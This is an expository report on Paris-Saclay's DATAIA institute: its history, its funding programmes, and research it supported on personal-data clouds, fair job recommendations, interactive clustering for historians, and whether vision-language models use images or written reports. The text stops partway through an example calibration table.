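# The DATAIA Institute at Paris-Saclay and its research on trustworthy, transparent and fair AI

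## What DATAIA is, what it set out to study and how it funds research

DATAIA is the artificial intelligence institute of Université Paris-Saclay, a research university south of Paris. It dates from 2017 and is funded by public grants, most of them from the French state. It is more a coordinating body than a laboratory. Its members are universities, engineering schools and national research organisations, whose scientists keep their posts in their own laboratories. DATAIA launches calls for projects, pays for doctoral students and organises seminars. It also funds chairs, which are multi-year research grants that let one or more named researchers build a team. Wassermann (2025), in *The Institute of Artificial Intelligence at Paris-Saclay University*, counted 17 founding members, six associate members and 46 industrial partners.

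Trustworthy AI has been one of the institute's themes from the start. The term covers AI that meets stated requirements such as explainability, fairness, robustness, privacy and accountability.

### Origins and direction

DATAIA began as a bid for funding from the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), the French national research agency. In February and September 2016, ANR opened two rounds of its "Instituts Convergences" programme, which aimed to create a handful of centres for research and teaching that would each apply several disciplines to one large social or economic question. ANR's *Instituts Convergences* records 46 distinct proposals and ten winners, which shared €103.1 million. DATAIA, then called I2-Drive, was not selected in the first round despite good marks, but succeeded in the second. In October 2017, ANR signed a contract promising €9.86 million to a consortium of 18 partners,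 with mathematics and computer science as the main discipline and the social sciences and humanities as the second.

By the end of 2018, 19 months after the project officially started, DATAIA had spent only €304,470, or about 3% of the grant. ANR found similar delays at most of the ten institutes and attributed them to consortium agreements that many partners had to sign and to long recruitment procedures for doctoral students and postdocs. The grant therefore paid for little of the research from 2017 and 2018 that carries the DATAIA name.

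Inria, the French national institute for computer science, steered DATAIA through its Saclay centre. DATAIA's first director was Nozha Boujemaa, an Inria researcher who specialised in machine learning and image retrieval. The institute had more than 130 researchers from 14 institutions at its launch, according to its press note *Les experts de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018). The note offered journalists a list of the institute's experts. DATAIA issued it a week after Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, gave the French president his report on AI.

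DATAIA developed within a loose community of institutions around Saclay, some of which later formed a separate group, the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. In March 2021 Université Paris-Saclay (2021) announced that DATAIA was now fully part of the university. Bertrand Thirion, a brain-imaging researcher at Inria and then DATAIA's director, spoke of having "repositioned" it as the university's own AI institute, while work with Institut Polytechnique de Paris and the business school HEC would continue. WAICF's *Institut DATAIA*, the institute's exhibitor page for a trade fair, dates the change to January 2021. Frédéric Pascal, an applied mathematician at the engineering school CentraleSupélec, became deputy director in 2021 and director in 2023. He has also been the university's vice-president for AI since 2025, as Université Paris-Saclay (2025) announced.

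Figures for the institute's size need some care because they count everyone who works in the member laboratories, whoever pays them. The trade-fair page lists 1,200 researchers in 46 laboratories, and the university's 2025 press release lists "over 800" in 47. Institut DATAIA described its own staff in a job advertisement as a team of seven. Wassermann's key figures include more than 6,500 publications between 2018 and 2022 and 25 multi-partner research projects launched since 2018. The publication count needs the same caution, and the projects are a much better measure of what DATAIA itself started.

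### The agenda of 2018 and how its names changed

DATAIA's founding programme grouped its research under four challenges. One was turning raw data into knowledge and decisions, and another was developing a new generation of machine learning methods. The remaining two concerned society more directly: transparency and digital trust, and the protection, regulation and economics of data.

Under the heading of transparency and digital trust, researchers were to find ways of explaining algorithms' results, build fairness and responsibility into systems "by design", meaning before anyone uses them, and develop audits. An auditor feeds test cases to a finished system and examines the results, often without seeing the code. Researchers were also to work on causal discovery, which tries to establish what causes an outcome rather than what merely accompanies it. A bank may notice, for instance, that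 customers in one district repay late without knowing whether the district itself affects repayment. The last task was traceability, which means keeping a record of the data and processing steps behind a result so that someone can reconstruct it later.

The qualities that these tasks serve are easily confused. Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain why a model gave a particular output. A refused loan applicant might learn, for example, that her short employment contract weighed most. Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a model treats groups or individuals, under a stated measure. A CV filter that rejects equally qualified women more often than men fails one such measure, though it might pass another. Robustness is a model's ability to stay correct when its inputs change, contain noise or look unusual, as when a driver-assistance system still recognises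 a stop sign under snow.

Privacy concerns what others can learn about a person from data, or from a model trained on those data. A phone keyboard violates it by completing a sentence with a stranger's address. Accountability means that an identified person or body answers for what a system does, such as a named official in a benefits office who must correct a wrong automated decision. None of the five guarantees the others; for example, a bank can fully explain how its credit model works even if the model is unfair.

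Much of the 2018 vocabulary remained after the move into the university. In the 2021 call for its doctoral programme in AI, Université Paris-Saclay (2021) listed "Trusted AI" as one of seven specialised topics. It asked for methods that comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and that withstand biased or corrupted data. The topic also included auditability frameworks, "responsible-by-design" approaches and "equity-by-design" in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. A separate topic covered data management, analysis and protection, and there the university warned that sensitive training data can leak into deep neural networks.

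A year later, in the call for 2022, Université Paris-Saclay (2021) kept "Trusted AI" as a topic but cut its description, along with those of all the other topics. Wassermann's slides of June 2025 show a larger change. The main axes are now mathematics and AI, physics and AI, and AI for health. Trust, which accounted for two of the four challenges in 2018, is now among the "cross-functional areas" that projects in other fields may take up. It appears there under the headings "Data protection and ethics in AI" and "Digital sobriety and reliability", where sobriety means saving energy and computing resources.

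### TransAlgo and the Digital Republic law

When Boujemaa took charge of DATAIA, she also headed TransAlgo, Inria's scientific platform for the transparency and accountability of algorithmic systems. TransAlgo originated in France's Digital Republic law of October 2016, which requires public bodies to tell people when a decision about them is based on an algorithm. If the person asks, the body must also explain the main rules of the processing and how it applied them. The law also required online platforms to tell consumers clearly how they rank what they display.

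These duties are hard to enforce without technical tools. A citizen may receive an explanation that is false or too vague to use, and a regulator needs a way to check a ranking against what the company has disclosed about it. Inria set up the TransAlgo platform at the government's request to help develop such methods and make them available. The same person headed TransAlgo and DATAIA, and their agendas largely overlapped, which explains why audits were so prominent in DATAIA's first programme.

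TransAlgo does not appear in the university's 2021 survey of its AI work, its 2024 and 2025 press releases on the institute, or Wassermann's 2025 presentation. None of these documents records a closure or a successor. The platform probably did not remain part of DATAIA's programme after the change of directors, regardless of what Inria did with the methods.

### Project grants and doctoral programmes

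DATAIA has paid for research through a series of calls, each with its own funder and rules. In the table, a dash marks a figure missing from the announcements.

| Call | Date | Sum | Length | Selection | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 2018 | – | – | Call for projects | 5 |
| UDOPIA doctoral programme | 2020–2022 | €1.8 million from ANR, plus partners' money | 36 months per thesis | Doctoral school, then programme committee | At least 30 planned |
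| DeMythif.AI doctoral programme | Intakes in 2024 and 2025 | €3.024 million from the EU, plus co-financing | 3 years per thesis | One jury for candidates and topics | 30 planned, 25 reported in 2026 |
| AI4IDF regional theses | Yearly, including 2024 and 2026 | – | – | Joint supervision between institutions | – |
| DataIA-Cluster | Call in 2023, result in 2024 | €20 million | 5 years | International committee | One of 9 clusters |
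| Synergy chairs | Announced by 2025 | – | – | Teams and topics fixed in advance | 3 planned |
| Modular chairs | July to October 2025 | About €500,000 each announced | 3 years | Open call | At least 3 |

DATAIA first applied this agenda in its 2018 project call. It chose five projects, three of them from Inria's Saclay centre, according to Laboratoire DANTE's *3 projets du centre INRIA Paris-Saclay retenus par DATAIA*. DANTE, a law laboratory, took part in one of the three, GDP-ERE, which dealt with who bears legal responsibility when people store and manage their own personal data. Lawyers and computer scientists ran the project together, the kind of collaboration the Convergences programme was meant to encourage.

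UDOPIA, the university's doctoral programme in AI, shifted the emphasis from funding projects to funding students. ANR selected it in April 2020 and gave €1.8 million to co-finance 30 doctoral grants, or €60,000 per student. The first ten students arrived that October. A three-year contract at the 2022 rate of €1,975 a month comes to €71,100 in gross salary, before the employer's social charges, so every thesis needed a second source of money. The co-funders included the university, Inria Saclay, CentraleSupélec and DATAIA itself.

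The selection process changed between the 2021 and 2022 calls. In 2021 a student first had to be admitted by a doctoral school, and a UDOPIA committee then chose among the admitted candidates in June. For 2022 the university added an earlier stage. Supervisors submitted a project description of up to 2,000 words in January, explaining why the project counted as AI research, and a committee drew up a shortlist in February before students applied. Both calls used the same four criteria: fit with the programme's themes, scientific quality, the conditions for finishing the thesis, and its likely results and social or economic impact. Neither call reserved places for any theme, and a thesis on computer chips or medical images met the first criterion as well as one on audits did.

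During the same years, Paris-Saclay researchers also won a good deal of AI funding that DATAIA did not award. ANR financed 40 AI chairs across France with €22 million, and ten of them went to Paris-Saclay. Two of the ten concerned trust: Jean-Christophe Pesquet's Bridgeable chair used mathematical optimisation to study the explainability and reliability of neural networks, and Laurence Devillers's Humaaine chair studied the ethics of emotional interaction between people and machines. Several of the others concerned the brain. Wassermann's slides include the ten chairs among DATAIA's key figures, but ANR chose the holders and paid them. AIDA, a project with IBM on automating business processes, received €12 million from the state and €21 million from IBM and its industrial partners.

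DeMythif.AI, which followed UDOPIA, is the programme closest in subject to trustworthy AI. It is partly funded by the European Union through COFUND, a scheme for doctoral programmes that recruit internationally. Chevallier and Rousseau (2023) reported in *DeMythif.AI COFUND U-Paris Saclay* that the proposal tied for second place among 115 applications, of which the EU funded 27. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists three research themes: uncertainty, explainability and frugality, which means using less labelled data and less energy. Work on uncertainty includes calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated weather model gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them.

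The EU is contributing €3,024,000 and the programme runs to the end of 2028, according to DevelopmentAid's *PhD excellence program in Paris-Saclay to unravel AI uncertainty* (2024). That is about €100,000 for each of the 30 fellows, roughly half the cost of a thesis. Chevallier and Rousseau describe two ways to fund the rest. A company, a research body or an ANR project could commit half a grant when the supervisor proposed the topic, and a company would pay €100,000 over three years. Otherwise the successful candidate received half a grant from DeMythif.AI and had to find the other half, probably from a doctoral school. Topics were screened only lightly, and the main competition was among candidates. A single jury was to shortlist about 45 candidates, interview them and choose 15 candidate-topic pairs in each of two years. Applicants could be of any nationality but must have spent less than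 12 of the previous 36 months in France.

Sources give three different totals for this programme. The plan was for 30 fellows in two intakes of 15, but DATAIA's job advertisement reported only eight students selected in 2024 and 22 still to recruit. When DATAIA later announced "around twenty theses" for the autumn of 2025, it was evidently referring only to the enlarged second intake. By April 2026 the organisers of the fellows' monthly meeting put the total at 25 (*DeMythif.AI Breakfast*, 2026). If all eight of the first group stayed, the second intake brought in 17, five fewer than planned. No one has publicly explained the shortfall. One conjecture is that the residence rule and the search for a second half-grant reduced the number of candidates. The first fellows started in autumn 2024, so results are only beginning to appear. CORDIS's *PhD excellence program in Paris-Saclay to unravel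 AI uncertainty* lists a single publication, a study of clinical AI.

The Île-de-France region funds doctoral theses through AI4IDF, a network that DATAIA runs jointly with the three other main AI institutes around Paris, Hi! PARIS, PRAIRIE and SCAI. In 2024, one way to get a grant was through joint supervision by two of the four institutes, according to SCAI's *Call for co-supervised doctoral research projects in Île-de-France*. Applicants had three pages to make their case, including how their project fit the network's themes. SCAI listed these as learning and optimisation, language and dialogue, robotics and movement, and AI in health, education and creative work. The network says it aims to keep people at the centre of AI research, but none of its four themes is about trust as such. The calls continue each year, and the latest, SCAI's *Call for Co-supervised Doctoral Research Projects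 in Île-de-France* (2026), has a deadline of 20 April.

### The DataIA-Cluster and its chairs

The largest grant came from France 2030, the national investment plan. In June 2023 the government invited bids for "IA-Clusters", centres of research and teaching with world-class ambitions. Four existing AI institutes competed in a separate round. DATAIA entered the other one, in which bidders sent letters of intent and then full proposals. ANR's *IA Cluster* describes a committee of 16, chaired by Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Antoine Bordes of the company Helsing. Three members wrote separate reports on each bid, and the bidders then gave a half-hour presentation and answered the committee's questions for 45 minutes. The committee rejected three of the eight full proposals in DATAIA's round.

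Late in the selection process, the state cut the budget from €500 million to €360 million and shortened the projects from seven years to five. Université Paris-Saclay's *L'Institut DATAIA labellisé « IA-Cluster »* (2024) announced that DATAIA had received €20 million. This was half the average for the nine winners. The committee graded proposals under nine headings, which included teaching and environmental impact but not safety, ethics or trust. Bidders did earn credit for helping business and the public to understand what AI means for society. The university's own aims for the cluster are a little more explicit and mention economic and societal challenges "particularly in ethics, ecology and sovereignty".

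Most of the cluster's research money was to go into chairs. DATAIA chose the teams and topics for the three "synergy" chairs in advance. The topics were pre-trained models that need little data, foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks), and AI for teaching at scale. The "modular" chairs were open to competition. UVSQ, one of the universities in the group, advertised the call from 15 July to 16 October 2025, and according to Wassermann's slides the grant was about €500,000 per chair. He also announced €1 million for smaller research projects of around €100,000 each, and €10,000 for each working group.

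In May 2026 CentraleSupélec (2026) announced three modular chairs involving its own researchers, which share a little over €1 million over three years. That is about €350,000 each, roughly two-thirds of the advertised figure. Other members of the cluster may have won chairs too. In these three chairs, trust is an application or a hoped-for benefit. One studies how to balance competing objectives, with fairness between groups as an example. Another examines how mutated blood cells affect tumours, using explainable AI as one of its tools. The third looks for the mathematical principles of attention, the mechanism at the core of large language models, and its holders hope that a better theory will lead to more interpretable, reliable and robust systems.

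None of these documents gives a budget for trustworthy AI alone. ANR's accounts for the founding grant give figures only for the institute as a whole. UDOPIA had no quotas by theme, DeMythif.AI's three axes share one fund, and the cluster's €20 million covers teaching as well as research. Estimating the amount would mean going through the individual projects and theses and judging how much of each was about trust.

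## Protecting personal data and treating groups fairly

GDP-ERE, the 2018 project on responsibility for self-managed data, had five leaders: the computer scientists Nicolas Anciaux, Philippe Pucheral and Guillaume Scerri of Inria, and the lawyers Mélanie Clément-Fontaine and Célia Zolynski of UVSQ. According to Laboratoire DANTE, they planned to compare technical designs for storing personal data with the GDPR's rules on responsibility, and then propose changes to both.

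### Data portability and the personal cloud

The project started from the right to data portability in Article 20 of the GDPR. People can ask a company for a copy of their data in a format that other software can read, or ask it to send the data directly to another company. The right covers only data that the person provided, and only if the company processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract.

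Lawmakers mainly wanted to help customers change suppliers, as they had done earlier by letting people keep their phone numbers when they switched operators. In *Empowerment and Big Personal Data*, Anciaux, Zolynski and colleagues (2021) call this "weak" empowerment. They define "strong" empowerment as moving the data to a personal cloud, where people store their own data and decide who may compute on it. Small programs called connectors fetch records from the owner's bank, employer and other services. The owner can then combine these records, for instance by matching a prescription with the reimbursement on a bank statement.

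A personal cloud also changes where computation happens. A smart electricity meter normally sends the supplier detailed readings, which reveal a good deal about what people do at home. With a personal cloud, the supplier could instead send its billing program to the customer's system and receive only the total. The customer would need to know that the program leaks nothing else, and the supplier would need proof that the customer had not deleted readings to lower the bill. Anciaux and colleagues call this two-way guarantee "bilateral trust" and consider it poorly developed in existing products.

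The risks of a personal cloud depend on where it runs. A company that hosts millions of personal clouds is an attractive target for attackers, and its customers have to trust it not to use their data for other purposes. If the cloud runs on a box at home, a successful attack exposes only one person's data, but the owner has to maintain the box and may lose everything on it.

### Who is the data controller?

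The GDPR places most duties on the data controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A controller needs a legal basis, such as consent. It must state its purpose, collect only the data it needs for that purpose and keep that data secure. The controller is usually easy to identify when a bank holds the data, but much harder to identify with a personal cloud.

The owner decides what happens to the data, which suggests that she is the controller. However, the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so she may have none of a controller's duties. The cloud supplier could also be a controller, but on Anciaux and colleagues' reading of the law, only if it decides essential matters such as which data to process, how long to keep them and who can see them. A supplier that leaves these choices to its customers could argue that it merely provides a tool. Together,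 the exemption and this argument may leave nobody with the full set of duties.

Giving people control of their data could also make them liable for problems they cannot prevent, a risk that Anciaux and colleagues call a "boomerang effect". The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that those who use another company's tool can be joint controllers with that company, but it is unclear whether this applies to individuals with a personal cloud. The researchers want the law to divide liability according to the system's design and each party's role in it, but they do not work out the shares.

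### A statistic computed by a group of parents

Their main example of collective use is a group of parents who worry about how much their children play online games. The parents want to know whether certain rules, such as shorter but more frequent sessions, reduce playing time in the long run. Each family keeps its child's gaming records in a personal cloud and doesn't want to show them to the others.

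The parents first write a manifesto that sets out the purpose, the data, the program, who will receive the result and the minimum number of participants. A regulator such as CNIL, the French data protection authority, checks and certifies it. Other parents can then download it and consent. When enough have joined, the software randomly assigns some computers to contribute data and others to combine the data.

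Ladjel, Anciaux and colleagues designed the security protocol behind this, described in *Trustworthy Distributed Computations on Personal Data Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2019). A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that protects the program and data inside it, even from the computer's owner. Each computer checks that the ones it exchanges data with are running the approved software. If a check fails, the computation stops and produces no result.

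Who is liable for an incorrect published statistic or a leak of a child's records may depend on who started the computation. In Ladjel and colleagues' version, a research laboratory, statistics agency or company starts it and acts as data controller, so that body would be the natural party to answer for a faulty program or a leak. In the parents' version, there is no such body, and the parents choose both the purpose and the method. They or their association therefore look like joint controllers, and a court might well refuse to treat a computation across hundreds of families as a household activity. The regulator's certificate would help show that the parents had acted carefully, but Anciaux and colleagues do not suggest that it would make the regulator liable.

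An attacker with physical access to a processor can sometimes infer the data inside its sealed area from side effects such as memory use. The other participants cannot detect the attack because the processor keeps working correctly. Even if the law held the attacker responsible, the protocol would provide no way to identify them.

Ladjel and colleagues try to limit how much data attackers can see by spreading the work over more computers. Suppose 10,000 people take part, each with one computer, and attackers control 100 of these machines. If ten computers combine the data, each handles about 1,000 people's records, and the attackers have a 9.5% chance of controlling at least one of them. If 100 computers share the work instead, the attackers need to control ten of them to see as many records, and the chance of that is about 5 in 100 million. But small leaks become more likely. By the same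 formula, the attackers have a 64% chance of controlling at least one of the 100 computers, which would expose about 100 records. Ladjel and colleagues report that spreading the work also lowers the attackers' expected gain, but on these assumptions the attackers would see about 100 records on average in both cases.

The team tested the protocol on eight computers with synthetic data. They measured its running time for up to 100 participants and used a model to estimate that larger runs would take tens of minutes. That is fast enough for a survey, but the protocol has not yet been tried with real families.

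DATAIA's contribution to this work is mainly legal and conceptual. The 2021 article credits both GDP-ERE and PerSoCloud, a separate ANR project, whereas the 2019 protocol paper credits only PerSoCloud. Riad Ladjel wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject at Paris-Saclay, *Secure Distributed Computations for the Personal Cloud* (2020). DANTE's *Lancement du projet GDP-ERE* announced that Sébastien Chaudat would begin a doctorate on shared responsibility for personal data, and he was still a doctoral student when he co-wrote the 2021 article. Work on the technology has continued, and Carpentier, Sandu Popa and Anciaux tested a related approach on real datasets in *Enabling secure data-driven applications* (2024).

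### Gender gaps in job recommendations

DATAIA also supported research on fairness between groups through VADORE, which develops software that recommends vacancies to job seekers. The team includes the economist Bruno Crépon of the CREST research centre and the computer scientists Philippe Caillou and Michèle Sebag of Paris-Saclay's LISN laboratory. They work with France Travail, the public employment service, formerly Pôle emploi. VADORE's *Using Data to Improve Job Search* lists DATAIA as a funder, along with the labour ministry's research department and J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials.

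In *Fairness in job recommendations*, Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023) examined whether software that recommends jobs treats men and women differently. DATAIA funded the first author's grant. The data covered 1.2 million job seekers and 2.2 million job advertisements in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region from 2019 to mid-2022. The software learned from about 242,000 past hires, and the researchers tested it on another 44,000.

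The software did not receive anyone's gender, but this provides little protection because a separate model could predict it with about 88% accuracy from details such as education, occupation and desired wage.

One measure of fairness is whether the software works equally well for women and men. It did slightly better for women, whose eventual job was among its top 20 recommendations in 36.6% of cases, compared with 33.3% for men. The researchers also compared the recommended jobs themselves, calculating the average difference between women's and men's top recommendations.

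Some of that difference may reflect what people asked for. To separate out this part, Bied and colleagues used the model Y = μ₀(Z) + τG + ε. Y is a feature of the recommended job, such as its wage, and Z is the person's search criteria and qualifications. G is 1 for women and 0 for men, μ₀(Z) is the expected value of Y for men with a given Z, and ε is noise. τ is the gap that remains between women and men with the same criteria and qualifications.

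To estimate τ, the researchers used double machine learning. They trained one model to predict the job feature from Z and another to predict gender from Z, then tested whether the two models' errors were related. This works only if there are men and women with similar profiles to compare, so they left out people whose gender could be predicted almost with certainty from their profile.

| Top recommendation, women compared with men | All job seekers | Comparable job seekers | Comparable, after adjusting for Z |
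|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | −2.3% | −1.6% | −0.4% |
| Weekly hours | −2.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Permanent contract | −4.0 points | −3.4 points | −1.4 points |
| Occupation with under 20% women | −41.1 points | −21.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Distance from home | −0.5 km | −0.2 km | +0.4 km |
| Fit with search criteria (scale of 0 to 1) | −0.028 | −0.019 | −0.011 |

The adjustment removes most of the gap, but some remains on every measure. Bied and colleagues put the unexplained share of the wage gap at 17%, dividing the 0.4% gap that remains by the 2.3% gap for all job seekers. Among comparable job seekers, the unexplained share is about a quarter.

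The "explained" part is not necessarily fair either. A woman may ask for a low wage because earlier employers underpaid her, and the adjustment treats that request as her preference.

The researchers also compared the recommendations with what happened in the labour market. Among people who found jobs, the adjusted wage gap was 1.0% in actual hires and 0.5% in the recommendations, though this difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer for weekly hours, where the gap was 1.1 hours in actual hires and 0.7 in the recommendations. Bied and colleagues conclude that the software reproduces existing inequalities without making them worse. Distance is an exception that they do not discuss. Women took jobs 1.7 km closer to home than comparable men did, but the software recommended them jobs 0.5 km further away. If women choose nearby jobs for reasons such as childcare, those recommendations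 may be less useful to them.

Bied and colleagues then tried to reduce the gaps by training a second neural network to guess gender from the software's internal representation of each person and job. Training penalized the software whenever this network guessed well, and a weight, λ, set the size of the penalty. At the highest weight, the unadjusted wage gap fell from 1.2% to 0.1%. The share of hires that appeared in the top 20 recommendations also fell, from 35.1% to 33.5%, and the drop was larger for women (1.8 percentage points) than for men (1.3).

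The smallest penalty also cut the wage gap to 0.1%, and it reduced the gap in weekly hours from 1.9 to 0.35, compared with 0.31 at the highest weight. The share of hires in the top 20 was 34.6%, higher than at the highest weight. An employment service would therefore have little reason to choose the highest weight.

These results come from past data, and job seekers may ignore recommendations that do not suit them. The employment service was not using the software when the study appeared. Vadore is now running a large randomised trial in which job seekers receive weekly recommendations. In some local job markets about 90% of them take part, in others 25%, and in some nobody does. A further group of markets uses the employment service's existing system. That system matches vacancies to people's search criteria instead of estimating their chances of being hired, according to the AEA RCT Registry's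 *Testing Recommender System with jobseekers in France*. Separate trials of the fairness adjustments are planned.

### Choosing between accuracy and fairness

The penalty in the VADORE study combines two goals into one score, and λ sets the weight of one relative to the other. Antonio Silveti-Falls of CentraleSupélec and Evgenii Chzhen of CNRS, the national research centre, instead study the Pareto frontier in their modular chair on competing objectives, such as accuracy and fairness. The frontier is the set of solutions in which no goal can improve without another getting worse.

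The two researchers plan to use o-minimal geometry to develop algorithms that find or approximate this frontier. This field deals with shapes that divide into a finite number of simple pieces, which excludes curves that oscillate endlessly. Many machine learning problems have this structure, which should make their frontiers easier to describe. CentraleSupélec's May 2026 announcement of the work contains no results yet.

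An example shows why the whole frontier is useful. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and 60 from group A and 40 from group B are suited to the job. The employer can tell who is suited and hires suited people first. Accuracy is the share of the 200 decisions that are correct.

| Selected from A and B | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in the share of suited people selected |
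|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 100% | 20 points | 0 |
| 55 and 45 | 95% | 10 points | 8 points |
| 50 and 50 | 90% | 0 | 17 points |

If the employer selects 55 people from A and 45 from B, it rejects five suited people from A and accepts five unsuited people from B, which makes ten errors in 200 decisions. Selecting 50 from each group leads to 20 errors. If fairness means equal selection rates (demographic parity), each 10-point reduction in the gap between those rates lowers accuracy by five points.

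A single combined score would hide the middle option. Suppose the employer scores each option by taking its accuracy and subtracting the gap in selection rates times a weight. The best choice is 60 and 40 if the weight is below 0.5, and 50 and 50 if it is above. The compromise of 55 and 45 never has the highest score on its own, although some employers might prefer it if they saw all three options.

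The conflict disappears if fairness means selecting the same share of suited people from each group, a measure often called equal opportunity. By this measure, 60 and 40 is already fair, because every suited person gets a place. Moving towards equal selection rates makes the result less fair. At 50 and 50, all the suited people in B get a place but only 83% of those in A do.

The number of places matters too. With 120 places, the employer could take 60 people from each group and satisfy both measures at 90% accuracy, but would have to hire 20 unsuited people from B.

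Mathematics can show the trade-offs of each option and rule out bad ones. For example, drawing 50 names at random from each group also gives equal selection rates, but on average only half the decisions are correct. Mathematics cannot determine which measure of fairness to use or how much accuracy to give up for it, which are legal and political choices. Someone also has to decide who counts as "suited". If the employer relies on past hiring decisions and those were biased, a model that copies them perfectly will still score 100% for accuracy and pass the equal opportunity test.

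## Explaining models and testing whether they can be relied on

A rejected job applicant, or a doctor who doubts a computer's diagnosis, needs to know what the result depends on. Researchers can build models that people can follow from the start, or they can take a finished model, change its inputs and see how its answers change. DATAIA and its doctoral programmes have funded both kinds of work.

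### Network analysis that historians can steer

DATAIA's HistorIA project brought historians and sociologists together with specialists in data visualisation. Jean-Daniel Fekete's Aviz team at Inria worked with Christophe Prieur of the engineering school Télécom Paris and with historians from two other Paris institutions. According to Inria, they wanted to build large historical databases and analyse them with explainable methods.

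Historians often study networks of people, such as everyone who signed contracts with a certain merchant. Clustering algorithms divide a network into groups, usually by looking for sets of people with many links to each other and few to anyone else. Different algorithms give different groups, and there is no single correct grouping, because the same people may be linked by family, friendship and business. Historians who use the standard software tend to try only two or three algorithms for lack of time.

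In *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Mixed-Initiative Social Network Clustering*, Pister, Buono and colleagues (2020) presented PK-clustering, a tool that starts from what a historian already knows. She names a few groups and puts one to three people in each. The software then runs 11 algorithms, some with more than one setting, and ranks the results by how well they fit her groups. She can see how many algorithms put each person in the same group, and can accept, change or ignore the suggested groupings. The software then proposes further groups for anyone left over.

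The ranking uses an edit distance, the smallest number of people the historian would have to move for each of her groups to fit inside its own cluster. Suppose she puts Anne and Blaise in one group, Claude in another, and Denis and Élise in a third. An algorithm puts Anne, Blaise and Denis together and gives Claude and Élise a cluster each. If she moves Denis to Anne's group, everything fits, so the distance is 1. The software breaks ties in favour of results with fewer extra clusters and those from simpler methods, such as grouping people by profession.

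The historian Nicole Dufournaud used the tool to study Marie Boucher, a merchant in seventeenth-century Nantes. She expected to find three groups: the Boucher family, the Antheaume family and the company named after both. She entered one name for each, and nine of the 13 algorithms that ran matched her groups perfectly. After reviewing the suggestions, she settled on four groups with 37 members in total and left out one man about whom the sources contain no information.

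Pister and colleagues consider the historian's hypothesis validated, but the match is weaker evidence than it sounds. With only one name per group, an algorithm matches perfectly whenever it puts those three names in different clusters, regardless of where it puts everyone else. Two of the tool's algorithms also take the historian's groups as input, so they match by design. Two or three names per group would have been a harder test.

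In another case study, the researchers acted as a conference organiser who wanted to group authors by academic lineage. They overruled the algorithms several times, for instance by giving two well-known researchers their own group instead of leaving them in a colleague's. The tool's final table records each person's group, each algorithm's suggestion, and whether the user accepted or overrode a suggestion. Readers of a historical article can then check how much of the grouping came from the algorithms and how much from the historian.

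Because of the Covid lockdown, Pister and colleagues could evaluate the tool only by demonstrating it to three practitioners by video call. All three found the process clear but complicated, and thought it worth the extra work. They worried that entering their own beliefs first would bias the results, though they accepted that picking two or three algorithms more or less at random also biases them. They also asked why some algorithms found the right groups and others did not, which the tool cannot show. Pister and colleagues deliberately left the algorithms as black boxes, arguing that people choose a car without understanding its engine. A historian who uses PK-clustering can therefore explain how she arrived at her groups, but not why an algorithm proposed them.

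*ComBiNet* (Pister, Prieur and Fekete, 2023) describes a second tool, which lets users select parts of a network with a drawn or typed query and compare them. Aviz's *Query and Comparison of Bipartite Multivariate Dynamic Social Networks* names HistorIA as the funder and offers a demonstration based on construction contracts from Piedmont between 1711 and 1717. This time historians took part in a usability study, and the researchers improved the tool as a result. The tool represents each document as a separate item in the network, linked to the people it mentions. *From Historical Documents To Social Network Visualization* explains that users should be able to go from a chart back to the original document, and that most of them should be able to understand the network. Alexis Pister's Paris-Saclay thesis, *Visual Analytics for Historical Social Networks* (2022), also addresses these questions.

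### Swapping a patient's image or report

Nobody can follow a large neural network in this way, so researchers have to test it from outside. In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text, to see whether they really use a scan when they are also given a written report. The DeMythif.AI doctoral programme paid for part of the work.

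The researchers first give the model a patient's image and report and ask for a diagnosis, such as whether a chest X-ray is normal. They then replace the report with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis and ask again. They also test the model with the original report and an image from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The original patient's diagnosis always counts as correct, so a model that used only reports would answer wrongly whenever the report changed and would give the same answer when only the image changed.

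The main measure is the negative flip rate, the share of correct answers that become wrong after a swap:

NFR = (1/N) Σ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ and ŷᵢ′ ≠ yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the correct diagnosis for patient i, ŷᵢ is the model's original answer and ŷᵢ′ is its answer after the swap. The expression 1(…) equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Restrepo and colleagues describe the rate as a fraction of the originally correct answers, which would make N the number of those answers, but their formula does not make this clear. If a model gets 80 of 100 patients right and 60 of those 80 answers flip, the rate is 0.75 by their description, but it would be 0.60 if N meant all 100 patients.

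The researchers tested six open models. LLaVA 1.5, Qwen-2 VL, Llama 3.2 and Janus-Pro are general-purpose, while LLaVA-Med and MedGemma were trained on medical data. The researchers used 10,000 chest X-rays with radiology reports from the MIMIC-CXR collection, and 2,000 eye scans with clinical notes from FairVLMed. For the eye scans, the question was whether the patient had glaucoma. All the prompts were "zero-shot", meaning they contained no worked examples.

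Swapping the report did far more damage than swapping the image, which had little effect. On the chest X-rays, the flip rate after a report swap was above 0.60 for LLaVA 1.5 and above 0.75 for Qwen-2 VL, and some models did much worse than chance. LLaVA-Med showed a smaller gap than the general-purpose models, but medical training did not remove the problem. Many models still worked reasonably well with the text alone but became much worse with the image alone.

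### Measuring confidence

Restrepo and colleagues also examined the models' calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. They measured confidence by the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. They then calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

To calculate it, one sorts the n answers into bins by confidence; Restrepo and colleagues used ten. For each bin Bₘ, acc is the share of correct answers and conf is the average confidence. The ECE is the average gap between the two, with larger bins counting for more. Suppose a model gives 100 answers that fall into two bins:

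| Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
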